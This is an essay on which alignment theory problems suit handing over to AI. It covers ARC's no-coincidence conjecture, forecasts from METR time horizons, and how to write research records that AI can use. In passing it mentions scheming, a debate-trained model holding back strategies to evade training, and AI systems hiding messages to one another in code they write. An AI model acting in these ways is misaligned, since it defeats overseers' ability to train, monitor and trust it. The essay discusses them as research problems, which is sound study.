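Longer lists would not necessarily help. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that good open problems may become scarce even though the supply of possible ones is infinite. Anyone can pose a new problem by asking for a very distant digit of pi, but a fruitful problem has to be within reach of known techniques without being too easy, and working on it has to reveal something about other questions.

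### How far this carries over to alignment

The comparison holds best for parts of alignment theory that already look like mathematics. Lorell's proof about natural latents, for example, followed the same pattern as many of these results. Negative answers can be useful there too. Gödel's theorem already matters in agent foundations. An agent that will only hand over to a successor it can prove trustworthy has trouble if the successor reasons as it does, because to trust the successor's proofs in general, the agent would have to prove its own methods sound.

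Most of alignment is more like Hilbert's sixth problem. "Explain how an AI system can come to do what people intend" has no test for being finished, and alignment's lists of open problems contain many questions like it. These questions also have much less theory around them. Weil could calculate examples by hand and require any future theory to reproduce them, but alignment researchers can't yet observe the superintelligent systems their theories are meant to cover.

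A badly stated problem is also more dangerous in alignment. The designed force in Navier–Stokes led at worst to an argument about whether the result counted, but a similar loophole in a definition of safety could lead a company to build a dangerous system.

Mathematicians also had time to wait. Hilbert's tenth problem took 70 years to solve, and Perelman completed Hamilton's programme about 20 years after it began. Fast AI may shorten such delays to weeks for precisely stated questions, as it did in 2026, but Hamilton left Perelman a method, a record of how far it went and the precise point where it broke down. An alignment theorist with only a few years would probably do better to leave a similar body of work than another list of problems.

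## What makes an alignment problem suitable for handing over to AI?

A theorist who wants AI to continue their work has to pick a problem that AI is likely to handle well. Five properties make a large difference: how easily work on the problem can falsely look like progress, how much of that work researchers can do in parallel, how short the subproblems are, how directly the problem bears on aligning superintelligence, and how readily AI companies would accept it. These properties are separate from difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis was extremely hard, but it had an exact statement, and Lean could check the proof that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026.

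### How the five properties work

Interpretability research shows how a field can seem to advance without reaching the results it needs. A few years ago, many researchers joined the field and easily got results that looked interesting. A method might explain 40% to 60% of some behaviour, judged by how closely a simplified description reproduced what went on in the network. But safety may depend on explaining more than 99%. If a model does something dangerous in one case out of 1,000, a description that is right in 99% of cases could miss every dangerous one. The results weren't wrong, and nobody had to cheat to get them, but researchers didn't know how high the percentage had to be.

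AI could make this much worse, because it will probably speed up experiments before it gets good at deciding what they should measure. If it produces 20 times as many papers and people are no better at telling which ones matter, most of the extra papers will be noise. Interpretability researchers did change course, partly because other researchers pushed back, but those critics could still keep up with the field's output.

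Companies can run many copies of a model at once, so AI helps more with work that splits into independent projects than with work that must be done in sequence. A researcher who studies how models behave under pressure can start a new project without waiting for anyone else's results. In theoretical research, progress often depends on answering one central question first, and people can't divide that question because they don't understand it well enough to know what its parts are.

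AI will be able to help much sooner with a research agenda that people can divide into tasks of a few hours than with one whose smallest useful task takes weeks. Tasks that can be done in parallel aren't always short. For example, a hundred people could build a hundred training environments at once, and each environment might still take a month.

Many lines of alignment research would probably converge on similar problems eventually, so the more direct ones are mostly those that reach these problems sooner. For example, to address scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims until it has a chance to pursue them, researchers could try to make the whole model robust against every hostile input. Or they could use interpretability to find the parts of the network that represent its aims and make only those robust. If AI speeds up both plans equally, the second should finish much earlier. Research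 can also be indirect because it solves a harder problem than necessary. Agent foundations would be an example if people can align AI without a general understanding of intelligence.

It matters whether AI companies accept a problem as worth working on, because they will probably direct most of the AI labour when it first becomes good enough for alignment research. Even if infra-Bayesianism were the best route to alignment, a company would be very unlikely to spend its whole automated research budget on it. A theorist might do better to work on a related question that is easier to explain to the company's staff.

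The properties interact. For example, running a thousand copies in parallel is a disadvantage if nobody can recognise a good result, since people then have a thousand times as much to sort through. How much relevant material a model has learned from probably matters too. Mathematics has a huge literature and proof assistants that can check answers to as many practice problems as a developer will pay for, while agent foundations has a small literature and no comparable way to check answers.

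### Four lines of theory compared

The table applies the five properties to four lines of theoretical work. An asterisk marks a judgment that alignment researchers have published. The other entries are new and rough, and specialists may well disagree with some of them.

| | Agent foundations | Singular learning theory | Mechanistic estimation | Theory of debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can people recognise real progress? | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually, for simple networks | On some parts |
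| Can it run in parallel? | Hardly* | Experiments can | Mostly | Partly |
| Does it have short subproblems? | Few | Many experiments, less theory | Many | Several |
| Does it bear directly on superintelligence? | Disputed | In part* | Only if it extends to trained networks | Yes, where single mistakes do little damage* |
| Would companies accept it? | Unlikely* | Possibly | More readily than agent foundations* | Probably |

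Agent foundations does badly on most of these criteria. AI could prove hundreds of theorems about a definition of agency that fits no real system, and no obvious experiment would expose the mistake. Problems such as self-modification still lack a definition that others can build on, so each step depends on the last and there are few short tasks. How directly the research addresses alignment depends on whether alignment needs a general theory of agency. If it does, none of the other three lines of research can replace agent foundations.

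Singular learning theory makes predictions that people can test on real networks. Resolution values this combination of theory and experiment because each filters out false progress in a different way. AI can run many such tests at once, although working out how far the theory applies to ordinary training will take longer. Resolution's founders also explain that the theory can't be the whole answer, because it might show when in training developers could best influence a model, but not what behaviour they should aim for. Companies might still want it, since a better understanding of training could improve their current methods.

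ARC's mechanistic estimation has the clearest measure of success. People can get a reliable answer by running a simple network on a very large sample, then check whether an algorithm comes closer to that answer than ordinary sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC could therefore turn the problem into a public contest. The research also keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory, which Resolution thinks people or methods from elsewhere in that field might settle.

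But this check is weakest for rare behaviour, which is what people most need to estimate. If something happens once in 1,000 inputs, a million inputs should turn up about 1,000 cases to compare with, but if it happens once in a billion, the same check takes a trillion inputs. AI might also spend a long time raising its scores on random networks without getting any closer to good estimates for trained ones.

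Theorists of debate have divided their problem up the most carefully. The alignment team at UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, sketched the argument a developer would need before using a debate-trained system for research inside the company. It rests on four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing strategy.
- At that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only a small fraction of the time.
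- Continued training stops the error rate from rising once the system is in use.
- Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The claim about wrong answers is largely mathematical, so AI could probably help with it. The main obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. In the team's proposed protocol, one AI breaks its case into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. The protocol works only if small changes in those probabilities have little effect on the outcome, and theorists could look for ways to weaken that assumption.

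The claim about training is harder to hand over. A model might avoid trying some of its best strategies so that training never reinforces them. The team doesn't yet know how to rule this out, though it considers the problem better defined than detecting scheming in general. The argument also requires human judgments that reliably reward correct answers, which a theorem can't provide.

A full solution would still cover only cases where single mistakes do little damage. A system that errs once in 1,000 decisions will make about ten mistakes if it makes 10,000 decisions before its developer retrains it. That may be fine for a research assistant in a sealed data centre, but not where one mistake could be catastrophic. The team also assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman.

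### How soon could AI handle long tasks?

The evaluator METR measures how long a task AI can manage by how long the same task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the time until AI reaches tasks of H hours is

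3.6 × log₂(H / 27) months

| Task length | Hours of human work | Doublings needed | Time from November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One work-month | 167 | 2.6 | 9 to 10 months |
| One work-year | 2,000 | 6.2 | 22 months |
| 130 work-years | 260,000 | 13.2 | 48 months |

So AI would manage half of month-long tasks by about September 2027 and half of year-long tasks by autumn 2028. These dates don't depend much on the exact starting horizon. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move every date by only about four months. The dates depend much more on the doubling time, which stayed within 10% of METR's figure throughout the reanalysis. At the seven-month doubling time in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), AI would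 need about three and a half years to manage half of year-long tasks.

The table's last row comes from the AI Futures Model, by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The model estimates that AI needs a horizon of 130 work-years to replace a leading company's coding staff. Under the naive assumption that replacing alignment researchers takes the same horizon, the model's date for automating alignment research is about 2031. The simple extrapolation gives late 2030. The dates are close because going from one work-year to 130 takes only seven more doublings.

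The forecasters have since come to expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. They define this as a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. This milestone is different from replacing coders and concerns AI research in general, so the forecast doesn't directly update the 2031 figure for alignment. But if they are right, 2031 is probably too late an estimate for the parts of alignment that resemble ordinary AI research.

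### Why theory may not follow the software trend

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable kinds of work.

Results from inside AI companies look worse than the benchmark. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

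That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own research. If the horizon doubled just as fast, starting from three hours instead of 27 would delay every date by about 11 months. But the horizon may double more slowly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the usual extrapolations predict. At 80% reliability, Naam's comparison implies a horizon of about 12 minutes, while extrapolating the benchmark gives nearly 27 hours. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI, but neither seems likely to explain a gap that large.

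Theoretical work is also harder to hand over because it depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to choosing a definition of agency than debugging is. Newer models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it at designing evaluations in a year, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

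It is unclear how long a task in foundational theory is. METR usually measures a task's length by timing people who succeed at it, which is already difficult for long software tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks over eight hours in its earlier test set. Nobody has yet produced a satisfactory definition of a correctable agent, so that task has no human time to compare with.

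The software trend may be too pessimistic for exact theorems. Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, when people had expected a similar project to take years. But METR might not count that as a single task lasting years. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or copies of an AI could share them. Much of a formal proof splits up this way once somebody has worked out the plan.

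Splitting a theory project into short pieces could also let AI do it sooner, but only if people can check the pieces. Suppose a project has ten steps and AI has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The chance that it gets all ten right without any checks is about one in 1,000. If people can reliably check each step, AI can retry it until it succeeds, which takes about 20 attempts on average for the whole project.

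Retrying won't always work, though. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each of the ten steps has a one in three chance of being one the AI always fails, it can finish all ten only about 2% of the time, even with a perfect check. People would have to break the steps it fails down further or do them themselves.

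### Easy to hand over, little left to prepare

ARC's contest is about as easy to hand over as any problem in alignment theory. It has a score, it allows many independent attempts, and AI could start from the rules. But a theorist preparing it further would mostly add promising ideas, and Chen and colleagues found that human ideas made no clear difference when agents already had a score to improve and a literature to read.

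Agent foundations needs human groundwork far more, because many of its questions still lack a definition or a test. But AI is also least likely to make good use of groundwork in this field. To illustrate with invented numbers, a piece of groundwork might raise the chance of a useful result from 88% to 90% on a contest problem, and from 1% to 3% on a vague question about agency. The gain is only two percentage points in each case, because AI would nearly always solve the contest problem without help and would nearly always fail on the agency question even with it.

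Groundwork should add more when people are close to stating a question precisely. Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture about natural latents had reached that point before Lorell used AI to prove it. But theorists who look only for problems that AI can already work on will tend to choose the ones that least need their help.

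## How is a vague alignment question turned into a checkable one?

Theorists usually get from a worry to an exact conjecture in roughly six steps:

1. Write down the informal worry and why it matters.
2. Propose a definition of the main idea.
3. List cases the definition has to get right, including cheap ways to satisfy it without addressing the worry.
4. State an exact claim, with every "for all" and "there is" in place.
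5. Find subgoals, such as simpler versions that someone could settle first.
6. Say what a proof or a refutation would change.

Most of the effort goes into proposing a definition, finding a case it gets wrong and trying again. One concern, for example, is that an AI system might hide messages to other AI systems in the code it writes. Two programs that always give the same result can still run differently, so a system could signal by choosing one or the other. In July 2025 Quinn Dougherty sketched a definition of this kind of hidden messaging in Lean on a mailing list, in a thread that began with Kumar's *contributing to an open problems list* (2025). Dougherty's certificate would show that two such programs also match in length, number of steps and whether they ignore an input.

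Dougherty had no example of anything people would ordinarily call a message getting through such a channel. The definition also didn't cover the much cruder trick of naming a variable "I will pay you a million dollars if you collude with me". So the definition was exact enough to write in Lean, but it didn't yet fit the cases people care about.

### From a coincidence to a conjecture

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) applied all six steps to a much vaguer belief. They formulated the result in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. ARC wants to explain, from a trained neural network's internal structure, why it makes far fewer errors than a random network, and its plan assumes that such an explanation exists. Researchers disagreed about that assumption, but it was too informal to argue about productively.

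The belief comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle. He proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians are confident that it does. If 11% of the digits were 3s, Gowers would expect there to be a reason. The reason can fall short of a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but their proof relies on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which are unproven.

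ARC needed a setting in which both "outrageous coincidence" and "reason" could have exact definitions. It took several attempts:

| Setting | The coincidence | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random graphs (points joined by lines) | Far more triangles than chance would produce | The principle held, but for an uninteresting reason |
| Circuits with a one-bit output | The output is always 1 | Many random circuits do this anyway, and trying a few inputs is enough to spot it |
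| Circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits | The output is never all zeros | Random circuits still don't behave like random functions |
| Reversible circuits | The property P, defined below | Nothing serious so far |

A circuit is reversible if every gate in it is, so you can always work out the input from the output. ARC's circuits map 3n bits to 3n bits. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

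Property P would be an extraordinary accident in a random circuit. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is roughly

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and you would expect about 1,000 of their outputs to end in ten zeros too. The chance of getting none is around 1 in 10^445. But some circuits do have the property, for the kind of reason ARC has in mind. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones.

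The conjecture is that there is a checking program V, which takes a circuit C and a piece of advice π and runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input), such that:

- For every circuit C with property P, there is some advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

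The order of "there is" and "for every" means that one program has to work for all circuits, but the advice can be different for each. The advice plays the role of Gowers's "reason", pointing V to whatever is special about the circuit. Without the condition on random circuits, the conjecture would be trivial, because V could accept everything.

The 99% figure also matters because if V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC doesn't believe NP = coNP either. Its weaker version lets V accept some circuits that look suspicious but lack P. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having P. V may be unable to determine which of these circuits have P, but it can accept them all because very few random circuits look like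 this.

A reader of *A computational no-coincidence principle* found that the conjecture is trivially true if circuits are made only of Toffoli gates, a common kind of reversible gate that flips one bit if two others are both 1. Such a circuit turns an all-zero input into an all-zero output, so it can never have property P, and V could reject everything. ARC's suggested definition of a random circuit avoids this because it picks each gate from all 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

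### What the conjecture leaves out

The exact version is about one property of circuits, while ARC cares about the low error of trained networks. One commenter thought ARC should try to show that the conjecture implies the result it needs, and sketched a version about transformers, the networks behind language models. The conjecture also requires only that good advice exists, so it could be true even if nobody had a practical way to find that advice for a particular circuit. And V might accept circuits for reasons that nobody would call an explanation.

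ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons, so a refutation would be more informative than a proof. If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in the way its research requires, and change direction.

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of early December 2026. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. Researchers might still find a particular V that convinces them. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

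There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Eric Neyman of ARC reported that small circuits with property P had obvious structure, but that may not hold for large ones. One sceptic argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, replied that the conjecture is only about coincidences too unlikely to occur even once among all possible circuits.

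With n = 30, it takes fewer than a million bits to describe one of ARC's random circuits, so there are fewer than 2^1,000,000 of them. The chance that a given circuit has property P by luck is about 1 in 2^1,500,000,000, so you would expect none of them to have it by luck. But this calculation treats circuits as if they were truly random, and the sceptics doubt that this is a good guide to the exceptions.

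### A definition that AI refuted

ARC has since concentrated on "mechanistic" estimates of what a network will do, though it still has no definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains the term mainly through examples. For instance, a mechanistic method must never assume that a model's average error is low because its error was low on 100 random inputs. The same rule applies to any part of the model and to any complicated object built from it.

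*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., 2026) describes an attempt to get around the missing definition. When you estimate an average from N random samples, the squared error is proportional to 1/N. Adding up the errors for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on therefore gives a total proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., a sum that grows without limit, though it is only about 14 after a million terms. Roughly, the conjecture was that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose total error stays finite. If so, people might have been able to drop the undefined word "mechanistic" and ask AI for estimators with a finite total.

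The ARC researchers found such estimators for several problems. About six months into the work, just before they planned to release it, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture. They checked it in Lean and concluded that their main conjecture was very likely false too. They also understood the counterexample well enough to be confident that it didn't just depend on a loophole in the wording.

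The proposed stand-in already had another problem. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly instead of choosing them at random, often keep the total error finite too, but they aren't mechanistic because they use only inputs and outputs.

Hilton and colleagues still sometimes find the stand-in useful as a goal for AI systems. They consider the refutation only a small setback for ARC's wider agenda, but they no longer prioritize this line of research. They also call the work a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time. It took about a person-year, much of it spent on a formal problem that AI predictably had a good chance of solving soon. This is good evidence for the redundancy argument when a question is already exact. Writing down the conjecture probably took far less than a person-year, and the model couldn't have refuted it without that step. ARC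 now puts more effort into concepts, writing and infrastructure.

### What if 7 × 8 were 57?

Some questions in agent foundations still lack a definition worth testing. One is how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true.

AI systems raise this question because they are programs, and what a program does with a given input is a mathematical fact. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10, and it will take the $5. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false statement, so "if it takes the $10, it will get nothing" is true because it doesn't take the $10. A program that relied on this sentence would have a reason to take the $5. People want a sense of "if" in which taking the $10 would lead to having $10.

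A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* explained why this is hard to make exact. There is no actual situation in which a mathematical falsehood is true, so people can't study one and describe what they find. They first have to do some philosophy to decide which properties an answer should have.

To see the difficulty, suppose that 7 × 8 = 57. Adding another 8 gives 8 × 8 = 65. But 8 × 8 is 64, so 64 = 65, and subtracting 64 from both sides gives 0 = 1. Any useful theory has to block some of these steps, and it needs a rule for which ones. It might have to meet these requirements:

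- Supposing one false statement doesn't make every statement true.
- Supposing a true statement changes nothing.
- If two machines do the same calculation, supposing a different answer changes what both of them display.
- Facts that don't depend on the supposition stay the same.

Without the requirement about machines, a theory could change "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 57" and leave everything else alone. Nothing would collapse, but the theory would be useless because every calculator would still show 56. The requirement about unrelated facts is unclear because nobody has defined "depend". If 7 × 8 were 57, a calculator should presumably show 57, but seven rows of eight chairs probably shouldn't contain 57 chairs if you only want to predict what calculators do. Perhaps they should if you want to know what the world would be like with different arithmetic.

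No proof can settle that, because the two people want the theory for different purposes. Once somebody has chosen a list of requirements, AI could help a lot by finding a useless theory that meets them all or proving that no theory can meet them. The commenter also warned that people could simplify the problem enough to solve it, then find that it no longer has anything to do with AI.

### How cryptographers defined security

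Cryptographers once had a similar problem. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of what a secure cipher was supposed to achieve. For centuries, people designed ciphers, others broke them, and the designers patched them or started again.

In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of security for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. An equivalent definition uses a game in which an attacker chooses two messages of the same length, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which it is. The encryption is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better than chance.

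Surprisingly, the definition requires a secure system to use randomness. If a system always encrypts the same message in the same way, the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key, see which result matches, and win every time. Some well-known systems failed for this reason in their basic form. A definition that only required the attacker to be unable to recover the whole message would have missed this flaw, even though an attacker who can tell "attack" from "retreat" has learned everything if those are the only possible messages.

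Goldwasser has since co-founded RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, to do something similar for AI safety. Its founders point out that in cryptography, definitions and methods developed together. A new protocol could suggest the right concept, and an impossibility result could show that the problem needed restating. The founders plan to use AI throughout, including to stress-test definitions.

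The precedent is encouraging, but cryptographers had an easier starting point. In their game, anyone can see whether the attacker guessed correctly. A similar game for "the AI does what people intend" would need a referee who could recognise what people intended. Cryptographers also had to extend their definition later, for example to cover attackers who can get other messages decrypted. They could learn from attacks on working systems, but some failures of a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to correct the definition.

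### What happened to alignment's problem lists

Researchers have tried several times to collect alignment problems for other people to work on. In the early 2010s MIRI argued that alignment was more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem, and tried to pick out parts of it that would appeal to mathematicians. Work on its technical agenda led to logical induction in 2016, but MIRI largely gave up on completing the agenda in time. By 2026 a commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* who recalled this effort wasn't sure which problems were still open and still seemed to matter. A list seems to need someone to keep it current, as Bloom does for Erdős's questions.

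The UK's Alignment Project has published problems in several research areas. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* separates established problems from new ones on which AISI knows of no earlier work. Some problems are very broad, such as how likely language models are to develop deceptive tendencies. Others look nearly ready to hand over but still need work.

One of the new questions is how fast models forget safety constraints during further training, and whether theory can put an upper limit on the rate. If that training can use any data, someone could train the model to break the constraints, and there would be no useful limit. So a theorist has to say which data the result should cover, which behaviour counts as forgetting, and how large a limit would still be useful to a developer. UK AISI also asks for a language of hypotheses in which an agent can plan optimally in polynomial time. That is closer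 to an exact problem, but a language that could express only one simple hypothesis might qualify, so the theorist still has to say how much the language must be able to describe.

In July 2025, Yudhister Joel Kumar and colleagues were collecting problems to present at ODYSSEY, an alignment theory conference. ARC had contributed technical and conceptual questions, and the organisers planned to include singular learning theory and scalable oversight. Dougherty, who works on formal verification for AI safety, often struggled to make such a list because much of the work was basic engineering. I know of no public record of which ODYSSEY problems people have since solved.

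The newest collection of open problems comes from the mathematician Lionel Levine. Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of them while he was writing a survey, *Math for AI safety* (2026), and he released them as a public repository organised into eight research agendas. Mario Brčić maintains a separate site, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which contains Lean proofs of relevant results and verdicts on submitted solutions to Levine's problems.

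Levine's repository shows that AI can write down alignment problems, so the claim that people must pose the questions is no longer literally true. It doesn't show how many of those problems are worth solving. ARC's conjecture is valuable mainly because ARC would reconsider its research if someone refuted it. A model could easily add "this would affect how we train AI systems" to every problem in the repository, but that would mean little unless someone who trains AI systems agreed. I would narrow the claim to say that people can leave much of the drafting to AI, but for now must still decide which answers they would act on. The best test of Levine's collection will be whether solving one of its problems leads anyone to change their plans.

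### Question banks and missing definitions

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* called for banks of 100 to 1,000 questions per researcher, so that if a powerful prover came out tomorrow, nobody would waste a week or two thinking of what to ask it. When a reader asked where the bank was, the paper's undergraduate author replied that it didn't exist yet because the language for asking the questions didn't exist. Lean lacked definitions of most of the objects they involved, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (situations in which no player gains by changing strategy alone). The student started a project to write these definitions, but it soon grew too big for one person.

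Mathematicians now have far larger banks of open problems. An AI agent that picks a problem from Left to Solve receives a brief with everything known about it. Google DeepMind's formal-conjectures project aims to reveal missing definitions as well as test AI, according to *Scaling the mathematics open problem benchmark*. Alignment has Levine's repository and the Atlas, but as far as I know, it has nothing close to hundreds of vetted questions per researcher.

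It is unclear how many of the student's missing objects are now standard in Lean. People can state some questions about how much computation algorithms need, since ARC checked its counterexample in Lean. Missing definitions are also a smaller obstacle than they were in early 2025. An AI system can probably translate the definition of a Nash equilibrium from any game theory textbook into Lean with little trouble, but no textbook has an agreed definition of a correctable agent.

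### Can anyone point to the parts that matter?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, doubts that better lists would help. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, he argued that it isn't feasible to direct people to the parts of the alignment problem that matter. They would have to live with unresolved questions for years, keep their basic concepts provisional, and resist switching to something easier to study. In his experience, people don't seem inclined to do that. He thinks that even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades wouldn't come close to a solution, though he says he may be deluded. He would rather see more research on increasing human intelligence.

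If he is right, seeding has a serious problem, because a written question might lose whatever made it important. Other commenters still suggested places for mathematicians to start, including ARC, Resolution and Vanessa Kosoy's agenda. Another said that a central part of a mathematician's job is inventing languages for things nobody could previously discuss. On that view, at least some mathematicians already have the habits Benson-Tilsen is looking for. Grothendieck, whom he mentions, is a good example.

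ARC's work on coincidences gives his objection some support and also suggests a partial answer. Its researchers made their belief exact by moving from neural networks to a much simpler kind of circuit, which may leave out the hardest part of the problem. But they also published their failed definitions and explained why they failed. A newcomer or an AI system can learn from these what the next definition has to get right, even if nobody can yet state the whole problem.

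## How should alignment research be written so that AI systems can use it?

ARC's failed definitions can help an AI system only if they reach it. They may be in its training data, it may find them by searching while it works, or someone may put them in its prompt, the text it receives at the start of a task.

Writers have least control over training data. A model learns from far more text than it can memorise, so it tends to retain what many texts repeat. It also can't have learned anything published after its developer collected the data. In *Automatically generated llms.txt*, a discussion about the forum software Discourse, a contributor remarked that models know the software very well, but as it was two years ago. In alignment theory, the definition a model has learned best may be one that its author has since abandoned. Giving each revised definition a new version number makes the versions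 easier to tell apart.

A model that searches may receive short passages instead of whole documents. A sentence about "the second condition above" is useless if the condition is in another passage, so each section should name the definitions it relies on. Polkadot's *AI Resources* (2025) describes how the blockchain project cuts its software documentation into sections in advance and labels each with its heading, address and page version.

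LessWrong now has instructions for AI agents, which can search the forum and fetch posts as plain text. Comments have a separate address, so an agent that fetches only ARC's post on coincidences would miss the replies. A compact option drops some of the mathematics and tables, which may be the most important part of a theory post.

A writer who puts text in a prompt knows that the model received it, but the model may know nothing else about the project. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures, every new attempt began in a fresh session. The agents therefore relied on a shared survey of the literature, a leaderboard and a forum to learn what others had tried.

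### What AI systems have to read now

*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) was the first large attempt to collect the field's writing. They gathered forum posts, preprints and other texts, then sorted the articles into five groups by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. One group, foundational research, contained most of the field's seminal work. Relatively few people had written this research, mostly on the Alignment Forum, and it had little connection with applied research. A model trained mainly on academic papers, or searching mainly through them, would have missed much of it.

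Volunteers continued the collection as StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, which holds between 10,000 and 100,000 items. The dataset's maintainer says in the comments on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that the public copy is out of date and that the software doesn't collect comment threads.

That post introduces a newer database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator started with about 350 papers and found roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as AI safety and wrote a short summary of each. An AI system with a particular problem can read all the summaries and choose which papers to open. But the citation search finds few blog posts, because they are rarely part of the citation network. The creator was still working on adding forum posts.

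Alignment Research Feed lets people and software search alignment articles by meaning, and provides a summary and key points for each. Its ten categories include forecasting and field building but not theory, so a paper on decision theory might well end up under "Other". No current collection that covers papers, posts and comments together seems to have fully replaced the 2022 dataset yet.

Even a complete collection would be hard to use, because researchers use the same words differently. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes a field with competing names and ways of dividing up the problem. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), annotators read the abstracts of 281 papers on language technology and initially needed 25 labels for what models were to be aligned to, plus one for papers where this was unclear. A search for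 "alignment" will return papers that use the word in all these senses.

Some of the most useful material is unavailable because researchers leave it in private documents. Kirchner and colleagues warn that some important topics may have no public record because people thought publishing would be dangerous. Failed attempts are probably the largest gap, since a theorist who spends three months on a definition that doesn't work usually has nothing to publish. An AI system may then try the same definition without knowing that it failed.

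### Blueprints

Mathematicians who formalise long proofs have already developed a good kind of record, called a blueprint. It divides a proof into definitions and lemmas, each small enough to work on separately. Every entry gives the mathematics in ordinary language, lists the entries it depends on and links to its counterpart in Lean. Software draws the dependencies as a graph and colours each entry to show how much is finished.

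Suppose lemma C depends on lemma B. Once somebody has stated B in Lean, a second person can prove C by assuming B, before anyone has proved B. If B turns out to be false, the dependency graph shows which results depend on it. Contributors also don't need to understand the whole proof, which suits AI systems as well as volunteers.

*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes what happened to the blueprint for sphere packing in eight dimensions. Maryna Viazovska, who had found the original proof, started the project with Sidharth Hariharan in early 2024. Almost two years later, the company Math Inc. used its AI agent Gauss to finish the formal proof, without telling the team beforehand.

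The team had mixed feelings, because nobody had doubted the theorem. The team wanted to understand the proof better and build a library that other projects could use, but AI-generated proofs tend to be long and narrowly focused on the task. Math Inc. has since promised to help revise the code. The blueprint had specified what to prove, but a finished proof met only part of the team's aim. A record for AI systems should therefore include what people want to use the result for.

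### What else alignment theory needs

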